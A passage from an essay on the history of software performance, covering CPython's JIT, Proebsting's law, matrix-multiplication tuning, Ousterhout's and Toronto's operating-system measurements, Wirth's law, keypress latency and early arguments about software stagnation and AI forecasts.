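Python's standard implementation did not include a JIT compiler until version 3.13 in 2024, forty years after Deutsch and Schiffman's paper. Jin (2026), in *Python 3.15's JIT is now back on track*, writes that in versions 3.13 and 3.14 the JIT was often slower than the interpreter. The interpreter was already recording types and replacing general instructions with specialised ones, so there was less left for the JIT to speed up.

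Jin, a volunteer on the project, then rewrote the part that selects code to compile. The new version records a trace, the sequence of instructions a program actually runs, along with the values it uses. His early attempt made Python about 6% slower because it needed a recording version of every instruction, which doubled the size of the interpreter. Then he misunderstood a colleague's suggestion and replaced the recording versions with a single recording instruction, which removed the slowdown. Recording increased the amount of code the JIT covered by 50%. Jin also removed unnecessary tests of whether a reference count had reached zero, which Python performs each time it lowers one, and this saved more time than he had expected.

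Python 3.15 came out in October 2026. According to *Python 3.15.0 (final) is here!* (van Kemenade, 2026), the JIT makes it 7–8% faster on Linux with Intel or AMD processors, and 11–12% faster on Macs with Apple's processors. These figures are geometric means, which Real Python recommends for averaging ratios, so one program that runs twice as fast and another that runs half as fast average out to no change. Individual benchmarks range from about 15% slower to more than twice as fast, according to *Community perspectives on the JIT*, a discussion among Python developers and users. The JIT is still experimental, and users have to switch it on.

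PyPy, a separate implementation of Python with its own JIT, runs the same programs much faster. Jin reported in that discussion that on the standard benchmark suite PyPy was 50% faster than a preliminary version of Python 3.15 on a Mac and 80–90% faster on Linux. The gap can be far wider on pure calculation. In one small benchmark in *Python performance and the new CPython JIT*, PyPy was about 20 times as fast as CPython, and GraalPy, another implementation, was about 40 times as fast. CPython 3.13 was only 1.3 times as fast as CPython 3.9.

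CPython can't simply copy PyPy, largely because of its C API, the interface through which libraries written in C work directly with Python's objects. These libraries depend on reference counts and on objects staying at the same place in memory. Many programs also depend on Python freeing an object as soon as nothing refers to it. Freeing an object can run arbitrary code, so the compiler often can't rely on facts it established earlier. PyPy imitates the interface, but this can make libraries slower. One participant in the discussion used a library for very large integers that ran five times slower on PyPy than on CPython. He found it ironic that the interface behind Python's success was now holding it back. The need to stay compatible with this interface is another example of Brooks's problem of conformity.

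The team has also been short of money and time. Its main sponsor withdrew in 2025, and much of the work now depends on volunteers. In June 2026 the Python Steering Council gave the team six months to get a formal plan accepted or remove the JIT from Python's main code base (*An announcement from the Steering Council regarding the JIT project*). In July Ostrowski, Jin and Bucher (2026) drafted such a plan, *PEP 836*, with a target of at least a 20% speedup by the first beta of Python 3.17. They want the JIT to compile whole functions instead of traces, mainly because the tracing code had become hard to maintain and explain to newcomers. An incomplete prototype was 4–5% faster than the interpreter after a couple of months' work, whereas the existing JIT had taken three years to reach 7–8% on the same kind of machine.

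### Proebsting's law

Ordinary compilers, for languages like C, have also improved slowly. In 1998 Todd Proebsting of Microsoft Research proposed, half in jest, that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He assumed that optimisation made programs about four times as fast, which is two doublings, and that compiler research had been going on for 36 years. He picked the numbers to echo the 18 months that people often quote for Moore's law.

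Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, checked the factor of four by compiling programs with and without optimisation on a 600 MHz workstation. He used the 1995 edition of the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of test programs. Eight programs that work mostly with integers, including a compiler and a Go player, ran 3.3 times as fast on average with optimisation. Nine scientific programs, which calculate with floating-point numbers (the usual format for fractions), ran 8.1 times as fast. Scott spread these gains over the 45 years since 1955 and got a little under 3% a year for the integer programs and a little under 5% for the scientific ones. He put the improvement in hardware at 60% a year.

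The floating-point result is less reliable than it looks. Two of the nine programs gained about seventeenfold, but the median gain was only 5.9-fold. Scott also took the optimised scores from the manufacturer and produced the unoptimised ones with the free GNU Fortran compiler, so some of the difference may come from using different compilers.

Even if measured perfectly, the ratio wouldn't show how much compilers have improved over time, because a modern compiler with optimisation switched off is still better than one from 1955. Scott noted that in this mode his C compiler still improved short sequences of instructions and looked for the most efficient translation of an expression, so the ratio leaves out any progress of that kind. It also doesn't show when the gains came. IBM's first Fortran compiler, released in 1957, already optimised loops heavily, so some of the gains date from the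 1950s.

Programmers also adapt to their compilers. They can write many small, readable functions because they expect the compiler to remove the overhead, so a better optimiser leads to clearer code but not necessarily faster programs. Proebsting concluded that researchers should perhaps concentrate on programmer productivity instead of optimisation. The computer scientist Bill Pugh, whom Scott cites, replied that optimisation can help productivity by making high-level features fast enough to use.

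Comparing an old compiler with a new one on the same machine is a more direct test. In *On Proebsting's Law*, Kapoulkine (2022) used the April 2010 and August 2020 versions of LLVM, a widely used set of open-source compiler tools, to compile a library that processes 3D models. The newer version took more than twice as long to compile it with optimisation. Most of the library's routines ran 10–20% faster, though a few ran slightly slower. Proebsting's law would have predicted a speedup of about 50%, and Kapoulkine suggested changing its doubling time to 50 years. But he spent only an evening on the test, and the library was already carefully tuned by hand, which leaves a compiler less to improve.

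Recent results are somewhat better. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compares LLVM 20 with a development version of LLVM 22, about a year newer, on SPEC CPU 2026, the latest edition of the same benchmarks. Average scores rose by 5% when the programs ran on a single thread and by up to 7.9% when they used the whole processor. A gain of 5% every year would double speed in about 14 years, slightly faster than Proebsting's law. But most of the programs hardly changed, and a few large jumps raised the average. A language translation program became more than twice as fast on an Nvidia chip, which moved the chip from well behind an AMD chip on that program to slightly ahead. ServeTheHome attributes this to the new compiler removing a bottleneck on the Nvidia chip. Compiler developers also pay particular attention to the programs in major benchmarks, so gains soon after a new edition may not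 carry over to other software.

### From six hours to 0.39 seconds

Even with a good compiler, a carelessly written program runs far below its possible speed. The best-known demonstration is the matrix multiplication that Chen sped up 53,292 times. Leiserson had used it in the 2018 version of the same MIT course, and *There's plenty of room at the Top* has a similar example. Both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, so multiplying them in the standard way takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. The machine has 18 cores. In Leiserson's lecture, each version of the program builds on the one before.

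| Version | Time in seconds | Gain over previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 times |
| C, without optimisation | 1,156 | 2.1 times |
| Reordered loops | 178 | 6.5 times |
| Compiler optimisation | 54.6 | 3.3 times |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18 times |
| Tiling | 1.79 | 1.7 times |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 1.4 times |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 times |
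| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 times |

Reordering the loops helps because the processor fetches data from main memory in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for eight numbers, and keeps recently used blocks in a small, fast memory called a cache. The matrices are stored row by row, but in the original order the innermost loop goes down a column of the second matrix, so each number it needs is in a different block. Swapping the two inner loops makes the innermost one move along a row, so it uses all eight numbers in each block. The worst order, which Leiserson also tried, took 3,057 seconds, about 17 times as long as the best.

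Tiling reuses data while it is still in the cache. To compute one row of the result, which has 4,096 numbers, the program accesses memory nearly 16.8 million times, mostly to read the whole second matrix. Computing a 64-by-64 block, which also has 4,096 numbers, requires only 64 rows of one matrix and 64 columns of the other, or about 528,000 accesses. The best tile size depends on the machine, and Leiserson found it by trying several.

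Modern processors have caches of several sizes, and the divide-and-conquer version suits all of them by repeatedly splitting the matrices into quarters. Leiserson's first attempt continued down to single numbers and took 94 seconds, because the program spent most of its time calling functions. Stopping at 32-by-32 blocks cut the time to 1.30 seconds. The last two steps use vector instructions, which do the same operation on several numbers at once.

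A JIT compiler can provide some of these gains. Java, which uses one, was nearly nine times as fast as Python, and a good JIT can do most of what an ordinary compiler does with optimisation switched on. A JIT can also use any vector instructions the machine supports, because it runs on the same machine as the program. An ordinary compiler avoids the newest instructions by default, since the program may later run on an older processor. But Leiserson also had to allow the compiler to rearrange floating-point arithmetic, which can change the last digits of a result. Ostrowski and colleagues require that switching on a JIT for Python not change a program's results, and a JIT that meets this requirement can't rearrange the arithmetic without permission.

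The switch to Java and C, compiler optimisation and automatic vectorisation together account for a factor of about 110. The remaining factor of about 480 came from changes that Leiserson made by hand. This split is rough because the gain from each step depends on which steps came before it. Some compilers can reorder simple loops in C automatically if they can establish that the matrices don't overlap in memory. Getting the same benefit is harder in Python, because a matrix built from Python lists consists of pointers to boxed numbers that may be scattered across memory. A different loop order gives its full benefit only once the numbers are stored next to each other. PyPy can store them this way automatically for a list that contains only floating-point numbers, but CPython can't without breaking the C API.

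Parallelizing loops automatically is difficult for a similar reason. The compiler has to prove that the iterations don't interfere, and in Python almost any operation might run code that changes something elsewhere. The compiler would also have to choose the right loop to parallelize, as Chen's example showed.

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues say part of the speed is lost because programmers solve a new problem by converting it into one that existing software already handles. Each conversion loses some efficiency, and the losses multiply. A program that relies on ten conversions, each 80% efficient, achieves about 11% of the machine's potential performance. They expect tuning to be most worthwhile in large components such as browsers and databases, where one organisation can change many parts together and many users benefit.

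But programmers can recover this speed only once. Leiserson's fastest version reached 42% of the machine's theoretical peak, so further tuning of the same calculation on that machine could make it at most 2.4 times as fast. Most programs also have less to gain, as Chen warned. Matrix multiplication uses each number thousands of times in a regular pattern, which suits caches and vector instructions, while a program that follows pointers through a database has few such patterns.

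### Fast libraries and cheap machine time

An experienced Python programmer would call NumPy instead of using the six-hour program. NumPy is a numerical library that passes the multiplication to compiled code, such as Intel's Math Kernel Library. Leiserson timed Intel's library at 0.41 seconds, almost the same as his own best version. A Python programmer can therefore get nearly all of the 53,292-fold gain with one line of code. AI software in Python also uses compiled code for the heavy calculation.

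Comparisons between pure Python and C therefore exaggerate how much Python slows programs in practice, at least when a library does the heavy computation. A faster interpreter may not help such programs much. If a program spends 80% of its time in NumPy, even an infinitely fast interpreter would make it at most 1.25 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A computational physicist in *Community perspectives on the JIT* expected little difference for NumPy code but still wanted a faster Python for prototypes.

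Libraries help only with operations that someone has already written, though. A physicist who invents a new rule for how particles interact may have to write the loop in Python, where it runs slowly, or in C, which takes longer to program. A JIT is most useful for this kind of code. Ostrowski and colleagues call theirs a "backstop" for whatever code ends up in the interpreter.

The usual defence of slow languages is that they save programmers' time, which costs more than machine time. In 2000 Lutz Prechelt of the University of Karlsruhe compared 80 programs that different people had written to the same specification. Those who used Python or similar scripting languages reported taking no more than half as long as those who used C, C++ or Java, and their programs were about half the length. But the groups weren't equivalent, because the scripting programmers were volunteers from the internet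 who reported their own hours, while most of the others were students in a controlled experiment.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mostly on how much a program runs. Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour, a processor core costs 5 cents an hour, and making a Python program 50 times as fast takes 20 hours of work, or $2,000. If the program runs on one core for an hour a day, the change saves about 5 cents a day and takes more than a century to pay for itself. If it runs around the clock on 10,000 cores, a 2% saving is worth $240 a day and recovers $2,000 in under nine days.

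This calculation includes only what the developer pays and leaves out the time users lose. If a program makes a million people each wait one extra second a day, together they lose about 278 hours a day.

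## From 1989: Operating systems measured against their hardware

A better compiler speeds up a program's own instructions, but programs also depend on the operating system to read their files, send their messages and decide which of them runs next. In 1989 John Ousterhout of the University of California at Berkeley began timing this work on a range of computers. At first he only wanted to compare Sprite, a research system his group had written, with commercial versions of Unix, but he noticed that his fastest machines ran the tests more slowly than he expected from their processors.

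### Ten machines and six operating systems

*Why Aren't Operating Systems Getting Faster As Fast as Hardware?* (Ousterhout, 1990) reports results for ten machines running six operating systems, all versions of Unix or close relatives. Ousterhout gave each machine a rating in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), his own rough estimate of its speed at integer arithmetic. The slowest was a MicroVAX II at 0.9, and the fastest was a MIPS M2000 at 20.

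His simplest test timed getpid, a system call that returns the calling program's identification number and does nothing else. Nearly all of its time goes into entering and leaving the kernel. The MicroVAX took 207 microseconds and a DECstation 5000, rated at 18 MIPS, took 11. Ousterhout divided the actual speedup by the one the ratings predicted:

(207/11) / (18/0.9) = 0.94

A score of 1 means that the system call sped up as much as the processor did, which was nearly true of the DECstation 5000. Most of the other machines with RISC processors, a newer type with simpler instructions, scored between 0.5 and 0.8.

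The scores fell when the operating system had more to do. In one test, two processes passed a single byte back and forth through pipes, which forced the system to keep switching between them. Most RISC machines scored about 0.3 to 0.5. In another, a program repeatedly read a file that the operating system already held in memory, and no machine rated above 6 MIPS reached 0.5. The DECstation 5000 had a processor 20 times as fast as the MicroVAX's but read the file only 2.7 times as fast, for a score of 0.13. Ousterhout couldn't explain why it did quite so badly.

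He blamed the low file-reading scores mainly on memory bandwidth. Reading a file from memory mostly consists of copying it from the kernel's memory to the program's. When he timed plain copying, without the operating system, the older type of machine copied 2.7 to 3.7 megabytes per second for each MIPS of processor speed, while all but one of the RISC machines copied 1 or less. Better software could make fewer copies, but the memory hardware would still limit the speed of each one.

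His other explanation, waiting for disks, was a matter of software design. Creating, using and deleting an empty temporary file took 100 milliseconds on the MicroVAX and 80 on a DECstation 3100 running Ultrix, its manufacturer's version of Unix, although the DECstation's processor was 13 times as fast. Unix made the program wait while the disk recorded each change to a directory, so that a crash would do less damage. Sprite kept new files in memory for at least 30 seconds before writing them to disk, so most temporary files were deleted before they reached the disk. Sprite took 17 milliseconds on the same DECstation, and a later version took 4. However, a crash could destroy the last half-minute of work.

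Ousterhout suggested keeping recent changes in memory that survives a power cut, or writing them to disk in one continuous log. Many later file systems use logs, and solid-state drives have replaced disks in most personal computers, so this cause matters much less now.

The lag was also smaller for a realistic job. Ousterhout's largest test copied a program's source files and compiled them, which took the MicroVAX 1,416 seconds and the M2000 72 seconds. That gave the M2000 a score of 0.88, and the RISC machines rated at 8 MIPS or more scored between 0.5 and 1.0 when they used their own disks. His results are good evidence that operating systems were speeding up less than processors, but they don't show that operating systems were getting slower.

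### Wirth's law

Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, made the stronger claim in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995): "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." He credited the saying, now known as Wirth's law, to his colleague Martin Reiser.

If processors become h times faster and software needs w times as many instructions for the same job, the job takes w/h times as long. Wirth's law holds only if w is greater than h. Ousterhout's machines don't fit it, since even the temporary-file test took less time on the newer DECstation. Wirth didn't demonstrate it either. He thought the software of 1995 would have been "utterly unusable" without hardware a thousand times faster, which would make w large but not necessarily larger than a thousand. He offered the law with a touch of humour and wrote that such laws can be neither proved nor refuted.

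Most of Wirth's evidence was about size. A text editor needed about 8,000 bytes of memory in 1970 and a hundred times as much in 1995, although it still inserted, deleted and moved text. Wirth blamed vendors for adding almost any feature that customers wanted and selling them all in one package, so every customer needed enough memory for all of them. He thought the main cause was probably time pressure, because programmers with a deadline add quick corrections instead of making the several attempts needed to simplify a design.

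Wirth offered his own operating system, Oberon, as proof that software could be smaller. He and Jürg Gutknecht wrote it between 1986 and 1989, and its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. But the basic system displayed only text and didn't have to run programs written for other systems, while most buyers wanted graphics and compatibility with those programs. Wirth knew how much compatibility mattered, and proposed another law about it: "Progress is acceptable only if it's compatible with the current state."

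Software has kept growing. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* estimates that a typical desktop application built with Electron, which bundles a copy of the Chromium browser into each program, contains at least 50 million lines of code. Size isn't a good measure of speed, because a program runs only a small part of its code after each keypress, but large programs do take longer to load. *Back to the Future*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, says that office programs often took as long to start from a fast hard drive as the programs of 1980 had taken from floppy disks. It also describes Microsoft Word as barely different from the 1980 word processor WordStar for the operations the essayist used most. These are one user's impressions, without timings, but few others tried to assess what people can accomplish.

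### Pike's talk

In *Systems Software Research is Irrelevant*, Pike (2000) complained about a lack of new ideas, not about speed. He argued that university and industrial researchers had stopped producing operating systems and languages that anyone outside research cared about. He called the talk a polemic and warned that it left out the optimistic side of his views. To support his argument, he compared two high-end workstations.

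| | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 33 MHz MIPS R3000 | 600 MHz Alpha or Pentium III |
| Memory | 32 megabytes | 512 megabytes |
| Network | 10 Mbps Ethernet | 100 Mbps Ethernet |
| Software | Unix, X Windows, Emacs, TCP/IP | The same, plus Netscape |
| Languages | C, C++ | The same, plus Java and a little Perl |

Pike concluded that hardware had changed dramatically while software was stagnant. But his table describes hardware by its speed and software by its name. Judged by name, the network hardware would also look unchanged, since it was Ethernet in both years, and Unix gained a great deal of code between 1990 and 2000 while keeping its name. The table does show that a programmer from 1990 could have sat down at the newer machine and started work. Pike was mainly criticizing research, since he thought there had been real innovation in the 1990s, mostly at Microsoft.

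He also counted the new operating systems presented at SOSP, the leading academic conference on operating systems, from 1979 to 1999, and found far fewer by the end. The counts were all in single figures, so a few papers could change the trend. A low count also doesn't necessarily mean there were few new ideas. In 1997, Stanford researchers presented Disco at SOSP, a program that ran several copies of existing operating systems on one large machine to avoid the need to write a new one. They later helped found VMware, which brought virtual machines to ordinary PCs.

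Pike gave several explanations for the decline. One was that a usable system had to support a long list of standards, for networks, web pages, text, file sharing and more. He estimated that 90 to 95% of the work on Plan 9, the operating system Bell Labs had built as a successor to Unix, had gone directly or indirectly into meeting standards set by others. The figure is a guess, but it illustrates the problem Brooks called conformity. A new operating system also had to imitate Unix to run existing programs, and users could then hardly tell the two apart.

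Pike thought scale was the most important explanation. A realistic system took many person-years of work and perhaps five years from design to final version, which was too much work for most university departments and too long for a doctoral student. Researchers therefore measured existing systems, specialised in small parts of them or made small changes. Pike called much of the measuring "phenomenology" and did not count it as research.

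Bryan Cantrill, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, agreed in 2004 that academic systems research had become less relevant. But Cantrill, in *Whither systems research?*, objected that Pike looked for innovation mainly in the parts of a system that users and programmers see. A new file system, debugger or method of virtualisation could be just as exciting as a new operating system. He also defended studying how existing systems behave, because people have to understand a system before they can find out what is wrong with it. His complaint was that researchers often described what they measured without explaining it. (Sun was about to release the source code of its Solaris operating system, and Cantrill hoped researchers would use it.)

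### What changed inside kernels

Cantrill's standard fits the following two decades better than Pike's. People still mostly use descendants of Unix or Windows NT, but kernels have gained several major mechanisms since 2000.

Virtualisation lets one physical computer act as several, each with its own operating system. IBM did this on mainframes in the 1960s, and Intel and AMD had added support for it to their processors by the mid-2000s. Linux gained a built-in version, KVM, in 2007. In 2026 cloud companies routinely rent out virtual machines, so a customer can get a new server in minutes without anyone installing hardware.

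Containers are lighter because they share one kernel. Linux gives each group of processes its own view of files, networks and other processes, and limits how much memory and processor time the group can use. The separate views borrow much from Plan 9, where every process could have its own arrangement of files. *Utah2014* (2014) extends Pike's table to 2014 and finds the stagnation even worse, but it also lists other Plan 9 ideas that survive in Linux. Docker made containers popular from 2013, and they are now a standard way to package and run server software.

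Kernel developers also had to adapt to processors with many cores. Early multiprocessor versions of Linux protected much of the kernel's work with a single lock, which only one processor could hold at a time. Developers gradually replaced it with smaller locks and with methods that let many cores read the same data without locking, and removed the last of it in 2011. In 2010, Silas Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues at MIT had tested Linux on 48 cores and found that it could scale without a new kernel design. Linux now runs on servers with hundreds of cores.

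With eBPF, which Linux gained in 2014, an administrator can load small programs into a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic or find out why a server is slow. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't, then usually JIT-compiles it into machine code. Large internet companies use eBPF heavily. Since 2024, eBPF programs have also been able to replace the part of Linux that decides which process runs next.

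Another addition, io_uring, reduces the overhead of system calls. Since 2019 it has let a program place many requests in a queue shared with the kernel and submit them all with one call, or in one mode with no call. Databases and file servers can gain a lot from this. But io_uring has had many security flaws, and in 2023 Google turned it off on its own servers and blocked Android apps from using it.

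Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many of the memory errors that C allows, became the second main language of the Linux kernel in 2022. In December 2025 the kernel's maintainers agreed to stop calling it experimental. Developers now write some new drivers in Rust, though the great majority of the kernel is still in C.

Each of these is a substantial piece of engineering, but most have a clear ancestor. A version of the stagnation claim popular among programmers around 2020 relies on this difference between engineering and new ideas. It dates the stall to about 1996, later than Pike did. Lisp, Unix, C, SQL, Smalltalk, Haskell, Python, Java and JavaScript had all appeared by then. On this view, except for machine learning, later work such as Go, Rust, Docker and the JavaScript engine V8 only refined earlier ideas, though usefully. The usual explanation is that the internet boom drew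 the most ambitious programmers to start-ups, which can't afford long-term research.

Any recent cut-off date is doubtful because ideas can take decades to spread, as inline caches did. An idea from 1997 could easily still have been on its way to most users in 2020. For example, Rust's method for preventing memory errors comes partly from research on ownership types that appeared in 1998, two years after the supposed stall, and the first stable version of the language came out in 2015.

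### Thirteen kernel operations over seven years

Ousterhout had compared different machines, so his scores mixed changes in software with changes in hardware. For *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations* (2019), Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues at the University of Toronto ran 36 versions of Linux, released over seven years, on a single Intel server. They timed 13 operations that matter most to a set of popular programs, repeating each measurement 10,000 times. The operations included reading a file, starting a process and sending a message.

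On identical hardware, 75% of the operations were slower in the newest version than in the one from seven years before, and most of the slowdowns were at least 50%. This is direct evidence that software became less efficient, at least for these operations. The comparison probably understates the decline, because the old versions predated the server's processor and couldn't use its power-saving modes properly, which slowed them down.

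Ren and colleagues attributed the major slowdowns to 11 changes. Four were security measures, four were new features or changes to existing ones, and three were poor settings.

The most important security measures protected against two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that became public in January 2018. A processor finds a program's data by consulting a page table, which lists where each part of memory is. Linux used to include the kernel's memory in every program's page table and mark it as off limits, which made system calls quick because the processor didn't have to change tables. Meltdown defeated this protection because affected processors could fetch forbidden data before they finished checking permission, and the data left traces in the cache that a program could detect by timing its own memory accesses.

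Linux's developers responded by removing nearly all of the kernel's memory from the table that the processor uses while running ordinary programs. The processor now has to switch tables each time a program enters or leaves the kernel, which raised the time for a round trip from fewer than 100 clock cycles to at least 400 to 500. The shortest file read, which had taken 344 nanoseconds, took 47% longer, even with a processor feature that reduces the overhead of switching.

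Spectre misleads the processor's predictions about where a program will jump next. The fix prevents these predictions for jumps whose destination the program calculates as it runs, which adds about 30 cycles to each one. The select system call, which checks which of several connections have data waiting, made 31 of these jumps and became 68% slower. Ren and colleagues reduced the slowdown to 5.7%, with no loss of protection, by having the kernel test for the common destinations and jump to them directly.

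Some of this stems from processor design rather than careless software. Processors had gained some of their speed by running instructions before confirming that it was safe, and the fixes removed part of that gain. AMD's processors and newer Intel ones don't need the Meltdown fix.

Other slowdowns came from mistakes. Linux's developers accidentally left a debugging feature switched on, and Ubuntu, the version of Linux used in the study, shipped with it on. It slowed the tests by 50% on average, and fixing it took 11 months. The code that tracks memory use for containers also slowed programs that didn't use containers. It made releasing a large block of memory 81% slower. More than six years after introducing the feature, developers began updating its records in batches, which cut the slowdown to 9%.

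Users could undo eight of the 11 changes through the kernel's settings and the other three with simple patches. When Ren and colleagues did so, Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, ran up to 56% faster, and the web servers Apache and Nginx ran up to 33% and 34% faster. Those are the largest gains in any kernel version. The average gains were 19% for Redis, 6.5% for Apache and 10% for Nginx. Some of the speed comes from removing security protection, which may be reasonable on a machine that runs only its owner's code, but not on one that strangers share.

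Linux changes too quickly for anyone to tune every release. A new version comes out every two to three months with 13,000 to 18,000 sets of changes. Google has more than 100 engineers tuning the kernel for its data centres, and they can take 6 to 18 months to tune a new version. *Linux syscall performance regressions explained* (2019), a blog post about the study, notes that system call speeds varied more between versions of Linux than its author was used to seeing with the database MySQL. It adds that all the study's results came from Intel processors.

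### Measurements since 2019

Later results are less discouraging, though none of them repeats the Toronto tests. Larabel (2026), in *Linux 6.6 LTS To Linux 7.1 Bechmarks*, compared Linux versions from 2023 onwards for the benchmarking site Phoronix. On the same AMD machine, Linux 7.1 was 13% faster on average than Linux 6.6. The tests were a mix of ordinary workloads. Many of these probably spend little time in the kernel, so individual system calls could have slowed without affecting the average much.

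A false alarm in June 2026 showed how hard system calls are to measure. Anvin (2026) reported that system calls had become about 13% slower since Linux 7.0, and the result was highly reproducible. His message to other kernel developers, *8aeb879baf12*, was named after the change he suspected. A week later he withdrew the report. For years he had used getppid, a close relative of Ousterhout's getpid, as his example of a system call that does almost nothing. The change had affected the small amount of work that getppid does, but not the time taken to enter the kernel. With a call that does even less, Linux 7.1 was a few cycles faster than 7.0. Ousterhout had a similar problem in 1989, when Hewlett-Packard's Unix appeared to answer repeated getpid calls without entering the kernel at all.

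Developers now catch more slowdowns automatically. Arm's *Regression Tracker* lists significant changes in speed between Linux versions on a range of machines, along with the progress of any fix. The kernel test robot, which tests proposed and recent changes to Linux, reported in June 2026 that one change to the kernel's locks had made a test of file operations 25% slower. The same change made a different test 33.4% faster. Whether such a change helps a program depends on which operation the program uses more.

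### What a slow kernel costs a whole program

The effect on users depends on how much of its time a program spends in the kernel. In the workloads that Ren and colleagues used to choose their tests, the share ranged from 3% for Spark, a system for processing large data sets, to 41% for Redis. Redis does very little computation for each request, but it needs the kernel to receive the request and send the answer.

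Suppose new hardware runs everything outside the kernel ten times faster but doesn't speed up the kernel. By Amdahl's law, Redis, with 41% of its running time in the kernel, would run about 2.1 times as fast (1/(0.41 + 0.59/10)). Even if everything outside the kernel ran infinitely fast, Redis would run only about 2.4 times as fast.

But this assumes the kernel gains nothing from better hardware, and most of Ousterhout's scores were well above zero. With a score of 0.5, the kernel would run five times faster when the rest ran ten times faster. The last column of the table shows the result.

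| Workload | Share of time in the kernel | Overall speedup if the kernel gains nothing | Overall speedup if the kernel runs five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 3% | 7.9 times | 9.7 times |
| Compiling Linux | 7% | 6.1 times | 9.3 times |
| PostgreSQL database | 17% | 4.0 times | 8.5 times |
| Chromium browser | 29% | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| Redis | 41% | 2.1 times | 7.1 times |

A kernel that improves more slowly than the hardware limits programs much less than one that doesn't improve at all. Redis would run 7.1 times as fast in the first case and 2.1 times as fast in the second. If the kernel's part became 50% slower, as many of the operations in the Toronto study did, Redis would run only about 1.5 times as fast.

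The share of time a program spends in the kernel isn't fixed, either. The Redis test sends many tiny requests, and programmers can combine requests so that each call into the kernel does more work. They have more reason to do this as the rest of the program gets faster, which is partly why developers wanted io_uring.

### From keypress to screen

People, including the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in 2000, complained about slow interfaces long before anyone measured them carefully. The best-known measurements are Dan Luu's keypress timings. He measured 30 milliseconds on a 1983 Apple IIe and 200 milliseconds on a 2017 PC running Windows, so Wirth's law is literally true for these two machines.

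Timings on the same hardware are more useful for finding causes. In the table The Mac Observer reprinted, a 2002 iMac took 70 milliseconds with Mac OS 9 and 120 with Mac OS X, its Unix-based replacement. A 2016 ThinkPad laptop took 110 with Linux and 150 with Windows. So the choice of software could add 40 or 50 milliseconds, though part of that may come from the terminal program. Luu typed in each system's default terminal and thought a slow one could add 20 to 30 milliseconds.

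Hardware other than the processor mattered at least as much. Running Linux, the 2017 PC took 170 milliseconds on a screen that refreshed 30 times a second. With a cheap graphics card and 60 refreshes a second, it took 90 milliseconds. Luu also found that his own monitor needed about 10 milliseconds to finish changing colour, although its maker advertised 1 millisecond.

Keyboards were slow too. In *Keyboard latency*, Luu tested 21 of them and found delays of 15 to 60 milliseconds between the start of a keypress and the signal leaving the keyboard. The median was 30 milliseconds, as long as the Apple IIe took to go from keypress to screen. Some of the delay is the time the key takes to travel. The keyboard also checks its keys only at intervals, often 100 to 200 times a second, while the Apple IIe checked them 556 times a second. Many keyboards then wait for the key's electrical contacts to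 stop bouncing before reporting the keypress. Luu didn't fully trust these measurements, because he had to press a key and a reference button at the same moment by hand. In a 2022 update, he wrote that some manufacturers had since reduced the delay.

Phones show that processor speed has little to do with how quickly a device responds. Luu measured how long a web page took to start scrolling after he moved his finger, and got 70 milliseconds for an iPhone 3GS from 2009 and 80 for an iPhone X from 2017, which had a far faster processor. He rounded his results to the nearest 10 milliseconds and wouldn't treat a difference that small as meaningful, so the two phones were about equally quick.

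Luu's sample was small and far from random. His keypress results cover 21 configurations of 13 computers that he happened to come across or that people lent him. The older ones include some of the simplest home computers ever sold, but 1980s machines with larger, more modern software were slow. A NeXT Cube from 1988 took 150 milliseconds to display a character, and a Symbolics workstation from 1986 took 300, longer than any other computer in the table, including the PCs from 2017.

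## 2000–2011: Software stagnation as an argument against forecasts of advanced AI

Around 2000, several writers predicted that computers would match the human brain within a few decades, mainly because hardware was improving quickly. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain does about 20 million billion calculations per second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by around 2023.

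Hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, at $1,999. At the lowest precision it supports, the card does about 1.7 million billion operations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly 4% of the computing speed Kurzweil had forecast for 2023. That shortfall would delay what he predicted but wouldn't prevent it, so the objection about software was more serious. Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient", because a machine would also need the right programs. His critics doubted that anyone could write them, and cited the familiar complaints about slow, bloated software as evidence.

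### Lanier's case against waiting for faster chips

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, made this argument in *One Half of a Manifesto*, which the website Edge published in 2000. Like Wirth, he thought software became slower and more bloated as processors became faster, and he called this a reverse Moore's law. He admitted he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. But he thought the basic techniques of programming hadn't kept up with hardware.

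Lanier blamed much of this on what he called brittleness. One wrong instruction can stop a whole program, so programmers are reluctant to change old code that works, and they add new code around it instead. As a program grows, it accumulates old code, and programmers spend more effort on small incompatibilities between parts written for different purposes. Deadlines make this worse, because few programmers have time to make the next programmer's job easier.

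He also argued that problems grow along with the hardware. People with bigger disks store more on them, and doubling the amount of data usually more than doubles the work. For example, comparing each of n files with every other file takes about n²/2 comparisons, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about 32 times as many files in the same time. A program that tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices needs 2ⁿ steps, so the same speedup lets it handle only about ten more choices.

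Lanier's own example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so he could search their contents. Around 1990 this took about an hour. In 2000, on a laptop far faster in every respect, he had to let the program run overnight.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Lanier presumably had many more files by then. If he had 100 times as much data and indexing took eight hours instead of one, the new laptop was indexing 12.5 times as much data per hour. The work of indexing also grows only a little faster than the data. Sorting a list of n words takes time proportional to n log n, so going from a million words to 100 million multiplies the work by about 133. Lanier himself gave a better explanation, which was that the size of disks had grown faster than the speed of the connection to them. That is a hardware imbalance, similar to the one Patterson measured between latency and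 bandwidth, and a better indexing program could only partly make up for it.

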